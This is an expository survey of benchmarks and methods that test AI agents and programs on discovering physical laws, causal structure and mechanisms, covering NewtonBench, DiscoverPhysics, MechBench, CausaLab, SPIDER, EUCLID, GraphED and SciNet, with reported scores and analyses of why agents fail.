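GPT-5 was the best of the 11 models in the original study. With a code interpreter, it recovered the following percentages of the laws:

| Task | Easy law | Medium law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law measured directly | 90.3% | 89.6% | 82.6% |
| Simple system | 88.2% | 78.5% | 59.0% |
| Complex system | 74.3% | 59.0% | 38.2% |

Without the interpreter, GPT-5 averaged 75.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.4%, but on hard laws in complex systems they scored 40.3% and 16.7%, and the other reasoning models scored below 6%. The effect of system complexity also varied by area of physics. Averaged over models, accuracy on the heat-transfer laws dropped from 68% in simple systems to 3.3% in complex ones, while accuracy for the speed of sound fell only from 60% to 45%.

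These scores come from noiseless simulations. When the researchers added Gaussian noise of level 0.0001 to the data, GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped by 12–16%, and it fell further as the noise increased to 0.1. The model's prediction error stayed fairly stable.

The noisy data probably still contained enough information to identify the law. If 0.0001 means one part in 10,000 of each reading, the two gravity readings above would still give the exponent to within about 0.0002. Part of the problem may be the scoring, which ignores the values of constants but treats an exponent of 2.02 as different from 2. A model that submits a fitted exponent of 1.502 instead of rounding it to 1.5 would fail, even though its law would predict very well. But a system intended for real instruments must handle far more noise than this.

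The code interpreter helped weaker models considerably but slightly reduced the scores of stronger ones. According to the study, this is because strong models use code to refine an early guess instead of looking for a different kind of law. In one task, heat depended on a quantity c to the power 2.5. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed that raising c from 1 to 2 multiplied the heat by about 5.7 and took the logarithm to find the exponent. With code, it tested one whole-number power after another, ran out of turns and submitted the textbook law.

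The general finding is weaker than that example suggests. Averaged over all tasks, using the interpreter lowered GPT-5's score by 2.6 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.7. These differences are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. The evidence about exploration, which the researchers themselves call suggestive, comes from counting phrases such as "what if" and "confirm" in the models' reasoning.

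### Newer results on NewtonBench

In November 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues tested three newer models in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. Their software, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses with the evidence for and against each one. Whenever the agent proposes a law, the software generates four candidates and has the model choose among them. Before the final answer, it makes the agent review the whole tree.

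| Model | Ordinary agent, all tasks | EpiCompass, all tasks | EpiCompass, hard laws in complex systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 16.7% |

EpiCompass helped every model, but none matched GPT-5's score from 2025. These are small or inexpensive models, so the table is weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. On MechBench, a benchmark described in the next section, Codex's recovery of observable laws rose from 35.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.5% with GPT-6 Astra.

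Of Flash-Lite's attempts with the ordinary agent, 25.1% contained claims that the agent's own data did not support, and in 15.7% the agent recognized conflicting evidence but kept its hypothesis. EpiCompass reduced these rates to 19.8% and 9.5%. It had less effect on the share of attempts that considered too narrow a range of laws, which fell from 16.9% to 14.8%.

Measurements take time and money in a real laboratory, so it also matters how many an agent needs. In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) ran 576 noiseless trials on NewtonBench's direct tasks, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Their procedure first changes one input at a time. A program then analyses the readings, the language model proposes up to five laws, and the program chooses new measurements where those laws disagree. Finally, the model writes its answer in a fresh conversation that contains the data and any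 draft law, but not the earlier discussion.

On medium laws with a code interpreter, GPT-4.1 used an average of 8.9 measurements with the program, compared with 43.0 as an ordinary agent, and its recovery rate rose from 37.5% to 43.1%. GPT-4.1 mini used 8.6 instead of 22.5, and its rate rose from 16.7% to 40.3%. These reductions don't fairly measure how well the program chose its experiments, because it could take at most four measurements per batch after the first, while the ordinary agent had no enforced limit. Choosing measurements at random worked about as well, giving 11 correct laws out of 24 with GPT-4.1 and an interpreter, compared with 10 for each of the two methods based on disagreement.

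The automatic analysis may explain much of the improvement. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of the readings, and for the medium law of gravity in the table above,

ln F = constant + 2 ln m₁ + 2 ln m₂ − 1.5 ln r

The fit therefore returns all three exponents before the language model proposes anything. The method works for any law that consists only of powers multiplied together. The only types of law that no version of the procedure recovered were those for damped oscillations, polarized light and the Bose–Einstein distribution, and none of them has that form. One answer for the damped oscillator predicted the frequency almost perfectly even though its damping term was wrong. Mandve and Fernando say that they have not yet separated the effect of the automatic analysis from that of the rest of the procedure.

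### The variables come with the problem

All of these benchmarks tell the agent which quantities to relate. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench alongside benchmarks from chemistry and biology, points out that NewtonBench's relevant variables are already known. In its gravity tasks, the agent must submit a function of mass1, mass2 and distance. It can set each of them to almost any value, and on the direct tasks it receives the force as a number. It may find that one of the masses has no effect, but it never has to discover that bodies have mass, as AI-Newton did by comparing experiments. PhysGym still provides the variables at level 4, where it hides their names.

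The agent also receives a working experiment. NewtonBench acknowledges that researchers normally have to invent the apparatus that isolates an effect, whereas its agents only choose the settings. The warning that the laws may have changed is another hint. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* includes a control scene with ordinary physics, in which three balls roll around a room with a grey tile that has no effect. An agent that expects every law to be altered could wrongly infer a new law there.

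## Language models tested on worlds with hidden causes

*NewtonBench* specifies from the start which quantities an agent should relate. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead leave some causes out of the data. The missing part may be invisible particles, the inner workings of a chemical reaction, or the causal links among the properties of an invented crystal.

### Twenty-two worlds with unfamiliar forces

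DiscoverPhysics, the benchmark from Wiemann and colleagues, has 22 simulated worlds. Eleven are public, including these:

| World | How it differs from ordinary physics |
|---|---|
| Yukawa | Attraction fades exponentially with distance |
| Ether | Everything accelerates in one preferred direction |
| Hubble | An outward push grows with distance from the centre |
| Oscillator | The force alternates between attraction and repulsion |
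| Three species | Particles that look alike pull with different strengths, and some repel |
| Dark matter | Ten invisible particles add their pull to that of 20 visible ones |

The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it places test particles, sets their starting velocities and decides when to measure them. In some worlds it also chooses their masses or charges. The simulator returns the particles' positions and velocities, with 5% noise in the positions. The agent can use a tool to fit the constants in any law it proposes. At the end, it submits an explanation in words and a Python function that predicts the motion of new particles.

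To pass, an agent needs both a good explanation and a good prediction. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation from 0 to 10 against a human-written rubric, and the pass mark is 9. For full marks in the Yukawa world, the explanation must identify the exponential fading, give a roughly correct distance over which it happens, and assign the right role to each of the two particle properties.

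The prediction threshold is looser. The mean squared error must be below 10% of the variance in the particles' positions, which allows a typical error of almost a third of their standard deviation.

| Model | Worlds passed in one attempt | Passed at least once in five | Average explanation score (0 to 1) | Prediction error relative to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50.0% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
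| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 4.5% | 0.29 | 6.7 |

Always guessing the average position would give an error of about 1, so some of these models predicted worse than that. The rate for one attempt is the more realistic measure of discovery, because someone investigating an unknown world could test five rival laws on new experiments but would have no rubric for choosing the best explanation.

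GPT-5.5 predicted more accurately than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. A wrong law can still predict well. In one run, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law for a world where the force weakens more slowly than that with distance. The fitted law easily met the prediction threshold, but the explanation scored only 5 out of 10.

In the world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law but failed the prediction test. One test particle passed through the source, where the distance is zero and the formula gives an infinite force. The agent's code handled this badly, and in one run it sent the particle 252 units away.

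### A force that changes sign

Claude Opus 4.7 both solved and failed the oscillator world, in runs that differed only in the random seed. The force there is proportional to

cos(πt/2) / r

where t is the time and r the distance from the source. After 0.1 time units the force is still 99% of its starting value. It falls to zero after 1 unit, and after 2 units it is as strong as at the start but repulsive.

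In the first round of the successful run, the agent detected oscillations in the particles' velocities. It measured over much longer times in the second round and inferred in the third that the force must change with time. After checking the fit, it submitted the correct law in the fourth round.

In the failed run, the first measurements looked like a steady 1/r force. The agent then chose very short experiments, in which a steady force and an oscillating one look almost the same. After a request to the fitting tool failed with an error, the agent moved to even shorter times and submitted the steady law in the fifth round. More readings at such short times would only have made the wrong law look better supported.

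### Ten invisible particles

Neither of the two best models proposed the hidden particles in the dark-matter world in any run. An agent could have looked for them by placing test particles in many positions and subtracting the pull of the visible particles. Any leftover acceleration would suggest a hidden source. Astronomers found Neptune in 1846 by similar reasoning from irregularities in Uranus's motion.

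GPT-5.5 instead explained the extra pull with a spring-like force towards the centre. Even with five adjustable constants, its law predicted poorly, and its explanation scored 2 out of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 made the visible particles' pull stronger to match the acceleration far away. In one run, it measured an acceleration near the particles 6.7 times what the visible ones could produce and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion.

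The two models had similar trouble with the three-species world. In all ten runs, they submitted a law in which every particle pulls equally hard. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles differed, but dismissed the difference as overfitting. Neither model placed a test particle close to a single source, which would have measured that source's strength directly.

These failures are more serious than a wrong exponent, because a fitting tool can correct a constant but cannot add an object that nobody has proposed.

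### Chosen and random experiments

Wiemann and colleagues also gave the agents random starting conditions instead of letting them choose their own. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose, while the open-source models did about equally well either way.

The two leading models used extra rounds differently. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Claude Opus 4.7 when the limit was two, four or eight rounds. Beyond four rounds its predictions kept improving, but its explanations and pass rate did not. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures as the limit rose, and at 16 rounds its explanations were better than GPT-5.5's. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants.

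On NewtonBench, by contrast, Mandve and Fernando found that random measurements worked about as well as ones chosen by a program. The results probably differ because every measurement in their tasks gives the law's output directly, whereas a badly placed particle in DiscoverPhysics may reveal nothing about a hidden cause.

### Noise up to 50%

Wiemann and colleagues tested the two leading models with more noise in two worlds, this time adding it to velocities as well as positions. Explanation scores fell sharply above 20% noise in the Yukawa world, but Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics of the ether world well at 50%. They attribute the difference to the number of particles, which is 2 in the Yukawa world and 26 in the ether world.

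The agent's response to the noise also helped. It noticed that two identical experiments had given very different positions, and estimated the noise at about 3 units. By its rough calculation, a particle 20 units from the centre would move only about 0.01 units in the first half unit of time. Under a steady pull, the distance moved grows with the square of the time, so in 20 times as long the particle would move about 5 units. The agent therefore planned long experiments and many repetitions.

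This is much better than GPT-5 mini's performance on NewtonBench, where even noise of 0.0001 reduced accuracy. However, the tests are not equivalent, because an explanation in DiscoverPhysics can be good even if a constant is slightly wrong, while NewtonBench requires the exact exponent. All the added noise was also Gaussian, so repeating measurements would reduce its effect, but would not reduce systematic errors.

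### One model as judge

A single language model from the same family as the highest-scoring agent graded the explanations. Wiemann and colleagues note that this judge rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher at three of the four round limits, which is some evidence against favouritism. They would still prefer to average the scores of several judges, and describe both pass thresholds as somewhat arbitrary.

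Claude Opus 4.7 also leads by only three worlds, with 11 of 22 (50.0%) against 8 (36.4%). Both models ran at their default reasoning settings, so they might have scored higher with more effort. The worlds contain few particles, and people designed their unusual laws.

The scores date from May 2026 and may already understate what agents can do, since GPT-5.5 passed more than 20 times as many worlds per attempt as GPT-5.4, its immediate predecessor in the table. A different benchmark gives an idea of how newer models perform.

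### From the law to the mechanism

MechBench, which 机器之心 described in October 2026, comes from the Tsinghua group behind SRHarness. Its 512 problems are based on 16 families of real mechanisms from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. The group altered each mechanism so that a remembered textbook answer would be wrong. Agents receive observations and some scientific background, and must recover the law the observations follow and the mechanism that produces it.

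Suppose that a spring and an elastic cord both hold the ball from the earlier sections, and that the cord pulls only when stretched. The recorded motion might fit a = −4x on one side of the resting position and a = −3x on the other. Those two formulas are the observable law. In the mechanism, the spring contributes −3x on both sides, and the cord adds −x only on the side where it is stretched.

MechBench checks the mechanism with a probe, a question about an internal quantity that the observable law does not give. For the ball, a probe could ask how hard the cord pulls when the ball is 10 centimetres from its resting position on the side where the cord is stretched. The answer is 0.1 newtons per kilogram of ball. An agent that had only fitted the two formulas would not know how much of the total pull comes from the cord.

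The press account gives a planet's acceleration towards the Sun as an example of such a quantity. This is an odd choice, because the acceleration can be calculated from the orbit alone. Masses or forces would show the difference between law and mechanism more clearly.

A probe is fair only if the evidence is enough to identify one mechanism. If a second spring replaced the cord, the ball might follow a = −4x on both sides. The springs could then contribute 3 and 1, or 2 each, and recordings of the ball's motion could not distinguish the two cases. The group therefore searched for equally plausible mechanisms that produce the same observations and removed the ambiguous problems.

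The group also chose a core set of 80 problems for closer analysis. Both models in the table worked through Codex:

| Result on the core set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Observable law recovered | 35.0% | 72.5% |
| Mechanism recovered | 13.75% | 47.5% |
| Mechanism wrong when the law was right | 64.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-6 Astra recovered twice as many laws and more than three times as many mechanisms as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra got the mechanism wrong in 25 of the 58 problems where it found the law. On the hardest problems, where the group had changed the mechanism in five ways, it recovered 50% of the laws but only 12.5% of the complete mechanisms.

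Giving the correct law to an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol raised its mechanism recovery on the core set from 13.75% to 45.0%. Finding the formula was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the agent still failed on more than half of the problems when it had the formula. MechBench gives agents finished data, so it does not measure how well they would choose experiments to find a mechanism.

*EurekaBench* found a similar gap on research problems. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), which combines mechanisms from papers in 14 fields with real datasets, also reports a substantial gap between agents' hypotheses and the true mechanisms.

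### The right frequency from the wrong causes

In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent studies imaginary crystals in a simulated laboratory. A crystal's properties, such as radiation, temperature and conductivity, affect one another and its resonance frequency. Each problem has new causal links and equations, so the agent cannot answer from memory. It sees earlier measurements and can change one crystal's properties, then has to predict the frequency of another crystal that follows the same equations.

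The agent also reports which property causes which. This gives a set of arrows that the researchers can compare with the true ones. Suppose that radiation raises temperature and temperature raises frequency:

temperature = 2 × radiation

frequency = 3 × temperature

An agent could find the second equation but reverse the first, reporting that temperature causes radiation. It would predict every frequency correctly, because the temperature of the new crystal is visible. But it would wrongly predict that heating a crystal makes it emit more radiation.

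The researchers score the arrows with F₁, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the agent found. A perfect answer scores 1. In this example, one of the two reported arrows is correct and the agent found one of the two true arrows, so F₁ is 0.5.

On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting scored as follows:

| Evidence available | Correct frequency predictions | F₁ for the causal arrows |
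|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observations and chosen interventions | 80% | 0.80 |

An intervention deliberately changes one property. If raising the temperature leaves the radiation unchanged, temperature does not cause radiation. Observations alone often cannot show whether temperature causes radiation, because radiation = ½ × temperature fits the same records as the first equation above.

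The 92% accuracy is compatible with a low F₁ because predicting the frequency requires only the equation for frequency, while F₁ counts every arrow in the system. An agent with a low F₁ may therefore have learned the direct causes of frequency well but little about how the other properties affect one another. That would not be enough to predict the effects of changing one of those properties.

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini on problems with four variables, replacing linear equations with quadratic ones. Its prediction accuracy fell from 48% to 24%. It still identified the causal arrows about as well as before, but it could not find the right equation for the frequency.

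*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports 20 scored trials, in which agents predicted well with the wrong mechanism six times and found the right mechanism but predicted badly three times. The study is unfinished and the trials are few, so these counts show only that both kinds of error occur.

### Why agents submit wrong laws

Wiemann and colleagues examined the runs in the 11 public worlds that missed the prediction threshold. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to assign each failure to one main cause:

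| What the agent failed to do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Calculate motion reliably at very short distances | 2 | 8 |
| Choose experiments that separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Write code that matches its own explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Distinguish a real effect from noise | 4 | 0 |
| Act on a poor fit | 2 | 2 |
| Continue experimenting for long enough | 3 | 0 |

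The classification is uncertain, because many runs had several problems and the model doing the classifying was judging its own failures as well as a competing model's. Individual cases are clearer. In one attempt at the oscillator world, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a steady force after only two of its 16 rounds. In the three-species world, GPT-5.5 made four fits in a row that stopped improving at the same large error, but it didn't try another kind of law.

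Such behaviour also occurs outside simulated physics. Ríos-García and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied how agents reason in eight scientific domains. According to Wiemann and colleagues, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26%. This happened even when the final answer was correct, so a benchmark that grades only answers would not detect it.

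In CausaLab, the agents typically used only about half of the interventions available to them. Successful runs left about as many unused as failed ones, so this alone does not explain the failures. The two groups differed in how well the final hypothesis fitted the agent's own data, with a match of 90.8% in successful runs and 45.6% in failed ones, according to the project page, *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*. In many failed runs, therefore, the agent already had evidence against its answer when it submitted it.

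When Yang and colleagues made GPT-5 mini check its hypothesis against all its data before submitting, accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60%. The model attempted each of the 50 problems once, so this is an increase from 24 correct answers to 30, which is promising but could partly be chance.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini the results of a ready-made series of informative interventions. Its accuracy on the same problems rose to 90%, but it recovered fewer of the causal arrows. The researchers conclude that supplied data cannot replace an agent's own experiments. However, a result contains the same information no matter who chose the experiment. The agent may have stopped working out the other arrows once it could predict the frequency.

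### Experiments on which the candidates disagree

A check of existing data cannot help an agent whose experiments never exposed the error, as in the failed oscillator run. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, takes the choice of experiments away from the language model. The language model only proposes possible laws. A separate program then does the rest:

1. It fits each law's constants and calculates how probable the law is, given the data.
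2. It looks for an experiment on which the more probable laws make different predictions.
3. It runs that experiment and updates the probabilities.
4. If even the best law predicts badly, it asks the language model for new ones.

This is Bayesian experimental design. In principle, it selects the experiment with the greatest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which law is correct. Suppose a steady force and an oscillating one are equally probable in the oscillator world. A measurement after 0.1 time units gives almost no information, because both laws predict nearly the same position. A measurement over several units can settle the question, a gain of one bit. The method would have avoided the mistake in the failed run if the language model had proposed an oscillating force.

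Murphy tested the system on simulated enzyme reactions from *LLM-AutoSciLab*. An agent can vary seven quantities, including concentrations, temperature and acidity, but some of them may have no effect on the reaction rate. Three example laws after 15 experiments show mixed results. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass:

| True law | Model Discovery Agent | *LLM-AutoSciLab*'s method |
|---|---|---|
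| Reaction rate levels off as concentration rises | Correct form | Correct form |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Rate proportional to a power of concentration | 0.115 | 0.018 |

On the second law, the older method fitted a product of powers of six of the seven quantities, a form that could not represent the reaction. Murphy's system found the true law but multiplied it by three unnecessary factors. The third law required a product of powers, but Murphy's system chose a formula that levels off.

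Murphy reports that the system learned more from a given number of experiments than the methods it was compared with, in tests on enzyme reactions, simulated blood glucose and a simulated neuron. Those gains come from the whole system, including its statistical fitting, and not only from the choice of experiments. The tests measured how well the system predicted new experiments, not whether it had identified the true mechanism. Murphy reasonably explains that different hidden mechanisms can predict the same results for every available intervention. Even so, the better predictions do not yet show that the system would find causes such as the invisible particles in DiscoverPhysics.

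## Attempts on fields, materials and quantum systems

Most of the systems described so far are made up of a few bodies whose positions instruments can track. A flowing liquid has a velocity at every point, a sheet of rubber has internal forces that nobody can measure directly, and an electron has no trajectory to record. Programs have had some success with all three, usually because researchers built more physics into them.

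### Fields that vary in space

A field is a quantity with a value at every point in space and time, such as the temperature along a metal rod. Its law is usually a partial differential equation, which relates changes in time to variation in space. For heat in a rod, the equation is

∂u/∂t = D · ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature, x the position along the rod and D a constant that depends on the metal. The second derivative is positive where a point is colder than the average of its neighbours, so that point warms up.

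Sparse regression can search for such an equation much as SINDy does for the spring. Each row of the table stands for one place at one moment, and the candidate columns include spatial derivatives. Calculating these from the data amplifies noise, just as it does for time derivatives. Suppose the temperature along a one-metre rod follows half a sine wave, 10 degrees warmer in the middle than at the ends, and thermometers 1 centimetre apart have random errors of 0.1 degrees. The random error in the calculated second derivative is about 25 times the derivative's largest true value.

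*Learning fluid physics from highly turbulent data using sparse physics-informed discovery* (Gurevich, Reinbold and Grigoriev, 2021) presents SPIDER, a program that uses the weak form, which moves derivatives from the data to a smooth function that the analyst chooses. The paper reports that a 2017 method without the weak form could recover a fluid equation only up to about 1% noise. The researchers tested SPIDER on a detailed simulation of turbulent channel flow with 26 trillion values of velocity and pressure, sampling 30 small blocks at a time.

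The researchers assumed that the fields are smooth, that the law relates only quantities at the same place and time, and that it stays the same if the whole apparatus is moved or turned. The last assumption shortens the list of candidate terms. Velocity has a direction, so every term in its equation must also have a direction that turns with the apparatus. This rules out pressure alone, for example. The list came to 15 terms, whereas the recipe behind the 2017 method would have given 101.

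SPIDER fits all the terms, removes the one whose loss increases the error least, and repeats. It stops when removing another term would more than triple the error. For blocks near the channel wall, four terms remained:

∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** + ∇p − ν∇²**u** = 0

This is the Navier–Stokes equation, the standard law for viscous fluids. Here **u** is the velocity, p the pressure and ν the viscosity. The second term describes how the flow carries its own momentum. The true viscosity was 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the simulation's units. SPIDER estimated 4.93 × 10⁻⁵ without noise and 4.97 × 10⁻⁵ with noise whose standard deviation was half that of each field.

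The program also found that the fluid does not compress. The equation for this has no time derivative, so a method that always puts ∂**u**/∂t on one side could not have expressed it.

In the middle of the channel, the viscous term was only 0.27% as large as the biggest term. Once the noise exceeded about 4%, SPIDER dropped the viscous term and returned the Euler equation, which describes a fluid without viscosity. That equation would predict the flow well in the middle of the channel but fail at the walls.

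The result at 50% noise is impressive, but the noise was independent and Gaussian, so it could average out over more than a million points in each block near the wall.

### A measured flow with two quantities missing

In *Robust learning from noisy, incomplete, high-dimensional experimental data*, Reinbold, Kageorge and colleagues (2021) applied a similar method to a real fluid. They passed an electric current through a thin layer of conducting liquid in the field of an array of magnets, and the magnetic force drove a weakly turbulent flow. They measured only the horizontal velocity, so the pressure and the driving force, which also affect the flow, were hidden variables.

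The researchers chose a smooth function that eliminated both the steady magnetic force and the pressure from the equation. The ball on the spring shows how this works for the force. If an unknown constant push F also acts on the ball, its equation becomes a = −4x + F. Multiplying by the smooth function φ(t) and integrating turns the last term into F∫φ dt. If the positive and negative parts of φ cancel, this integral is zero and the push drops out, whatever its size. The researchers removed the pressure similarly, by choosing how the function varies in space.

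The trick fails in a completely steady flow, because every other term also integrates to zero, leaving nothing to fit. The estimates became less accurate when the flow's variation over time was about as small as the measurement error.

Three of the five remaining candidate terms survived, giving an equation of the same form as one physicists had already derived from theory. But the coefficient for vertical friction, which slows the whole layer, was about 25% higher than the theoretical value. An earlier study had estimated that it would have to be 22% higher to explain when the real flow becomes unstable. The program therefore improved a known equation but did not find a new one.

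The researchers then used the equation to infer the driving force. The result was almost indistinguishable from the force they calculated from separate measurements of the magnetic field. This is a strong test because the search had not used those measurements.

### Steel, lithium and the work from Ningbo

A constitutive law describes how a solid material responds to force. It relates stress (force per unit area) to strain (relative deformation), and often to temperature and the speed of loading. Newton's second law does not supply this relation, just as it does not specify how hard a particular spring pulls. *Beyond empirical models* (Xu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) describes constitutive laws as empirical summaries, unlike conservation principles.

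There is usually no true formula to check a program's answer against. *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives a formula with nine fitted constants for an aluminium alloy, and one of the constants came out as zero. The paper argues that the formula agrees with what engineers know about the alloy, which first stretches elastically and then yields at a stress that depends on temperature.

An accurate formula can also be physically unacceptable. *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses a language model to guide a search for laws of rubber behavior. One accurate candidate violated the Drucker stability criterion, which roughly requires that deforming a material further takes work. The researchers attributed the violation to overfitting and chose another formula.

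Xu and colleagues, from the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, looked for formulas that whole groups of materials could share. They published their program, GraphED, in *Science Advances* on 12 September 2026, as 陈 reported in *把公式画成“图”，AI自动发现固体材料本构定律* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

GraphED evolves formulas in which some constants are left free. It fits those constants separately for each material, averages the errors over all materials and keeps the better half of the formulas. Group sparsity was similar in that it fitted one form of equation to all the balls dropped from the bridge, with separate constants for each ball. GraphED was tested on three tasks, all with data from published experiments.

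The team first used GraphED to describe how much stronger a metal becomes when it is loaded quickly. They collected 408 measurements of 40 materials, mostly alloy steels. GraphED's formula fits clearly better than the best existing one, with a mean squared error of 0.00069 compared with 0.0012. Both formulas have two constants per material. However, the preprint's main text describes no test on steels left out of the search, and there were only about ten measurements per material.

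The second task concerned strain hardening, the increase in a metal's resistance as it deforms permanently. The two best formulas fitted 64 curves from 12 materials almost equally well. Xu and colleagues chose the second-best because it rises smoothly and levels off, with no risk of becoming infinite at some strain. They then combined it with the formula for fast loading. Across ten materials, the combined law's mean squared error was 42% lower than that of the widely used Johnson–Cook model. For one high-strength steel that behaves unusually, they improved the law further with a correction they devised themselves.

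Lithium, the third material, is a soft metal important for batteries. At each of five temperatures, the program found that a normalized rate of permanent deformation rose roughly linearly with stress. The researchers then ran separate searches for how the slope and the intercept depend on temperature. The final formula had a relative error of 1.86%, but this close fit is weak evidence for a law, because each search had only five values to explain and could use up to three adjustable constants, and there were only four values for the effect of loading speed.

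People's choices shaped all of these results:

- They selected the variables and allowed only addition, multiplication, powers, exponentials and logarithms.
- Templates restricted how deeply the program could nest one operation inside another.
- A formula could have at most two or three adjustable constants, depending on the task.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the templates may bias the search. Their formulas relate only single numbers, so they cannot describe a material such as wood, which is stiffer along the grain than across it. According to 陈, the team has also applied GraphED to oil-extended rubber.

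### Finding a rubber law without measuring the stress

Stress in a uniform strip of rubber is easy to calculate: divide the pulling force by the cross-sectional area. In a sheet with holes, stress varies from place to place and nobody can measure it directly. *Discovery of Hyperelastic Constitutive Laws from Experimental Data with EUCLID* (Abbasi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this problem.

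Researchers using EUCLID sprayed speckles of paint on sheets of natural rubber, pulled them in a testing machine and used cameras to track how each small region stretched. A candidate law converts these stretches into stresses. If the law is right, the forces on every interior point balance and the forces at the clamp add up to the machine's reading. EUCLID chooses a small set of terms for the stored elastic energy, from a list of 521, that meets both conditions as closely as possible.

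The shape of the sheet matters because some tests cannot distinguish between terms. Let λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ be the factors by which a small block of rubber stretches in three perpendicular directions. Two common energy terms depend on

I₁ = λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃²

I₂ = λ₁²λ₂² + λ₂²λ₃² + λ₃²λ₁²

In a pure shear test, a wide sheet stretches by a factor λ, keeps its width and becomes thinner by the same factor, so the three stretches are λ, 1 and 1/λ. I₁ and I₂ then both equal λ² + 1 + 1/λ², so the pulling force depends only on the sum of the two terms' coefficients, much as the spring recording determined only k/m. A narrow strip also shrinks sideways, so I₁ and I₂ differ. Abbasi and colleagues used both tests and also pulled sheets with up to six holes, in which one pull produces many kinds of stretching.

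In work on rubber, researchers concluded that EUCLID is more flexible than fitting a law chosen in advance. But they had assumed that the rubber keeps its volume, behaves the same in every direction and has a stress that follows from a stored energy. They also allowed only positive coefficients, which rules out unstable laws. *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (2026) likewise builds in the balance of forces and the basic structure of the material law. Its program learns which environmental conditions affect which mechanisms, and how the material's internal states depend on one another.

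### Quantum systems without trajectories

Measuring a quantum particle generally changes its state, so instead of tracking one particle over time, experimenters prepare many in the same way and measure each one. Physicists calculate the distribution of results from a wave function ψ, whose squared magnitude at a position gives the probability density there. No instrument records ψ itself, so a program working from the measurements would have to invent it.

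In 2020, Iten and colleagues presented SciNet, a neural network meant to find the quantities underlying a set of observations. One part compresses the observations into a few numbers, and another uses those numbers to answer a question, such as where a particle will be at a given time. In one test, it received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. The numbers it found corresponded to the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, the quantities in Copernicus's theory. Its designers had assumed that these numbers change at a constant rate.

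Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, replaced that assumption with a second network that learns how fast the hidden numbers change. A numerical solver uses these rates to compute the hidden numbers at later times, and a decoder turns them back into observations. To decide how many hidden numbers a system needs, they trained versions with different counts and chose the smallest count beyond which adding more hardly reduced the error.

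They tried four cases, all with simulated data:

| Case | Observations | Numbers needed | What the numbers contained | Average error in the learned rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars | Directions of the Sun and Mars from Earth | 2 | Angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun | 10% |
| Gravity | Distance from a heavy body | 2 | Distance and its rate of change | 3% |
| Quantum particle | Probability density at 50 positions | 2 | Wave function and its slope | 1% |
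| Silver atom in a magnetic field | Probability density at 100 positions | 4 | Two wave functions and their slopes | 8% |

The third case is the most interesting, because the network received the density but not the wave function. The wave function followed a version of Schrödinger's equation,

d²ψ/dx² = V(x)ψ

where V describes the forces on the particle and differed between the 2,000 simulated examples. The network needed something like ψ for a good reason. Where the wave crosses zero, the density and its slope are both zero, so those two numbers cannot show how steeply the wave is crossing or what the density will do next. The wave function and its slope can.

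In the fourth case, the magnetic field was uniform, so the atoms would form a single stripe on a screen. Physicists learned about spin, a particle's built-in angular momentum, partly from an experiment in which a non-uniform field split the stripe in two. Li and colleagues found that their network needed two wave functions even with a single stripe. But the field had the same strength in all 4,000 examples, so the network could not learn how the field's effect depends on its strength.

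These cases avoid the hardest parts of quantum measurement. The network received complete densities calculated from the equation, rather than counts of individual particles, and nothing disturbed the state. The equation describes how ψ varies with position, not how it changes over time. The hidden numbers were mixtures of familiar quantities, and the researchers recognized them by fitting combinations of ψ and its slope. They would not have known what to fit if the theory had been unknown.

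### What stops AI-Newton from learning quantum theory

A quantum experiment does not provide the record of coordinates over time from which AI-Newton builds its concepts. In *AI for Discovery*, slides from August 2025, Jian lists three differences between classical and quantum systems:

- Measurement collapses the state, so an experiment gives only what went in and what came out, with no continuous observation in between.
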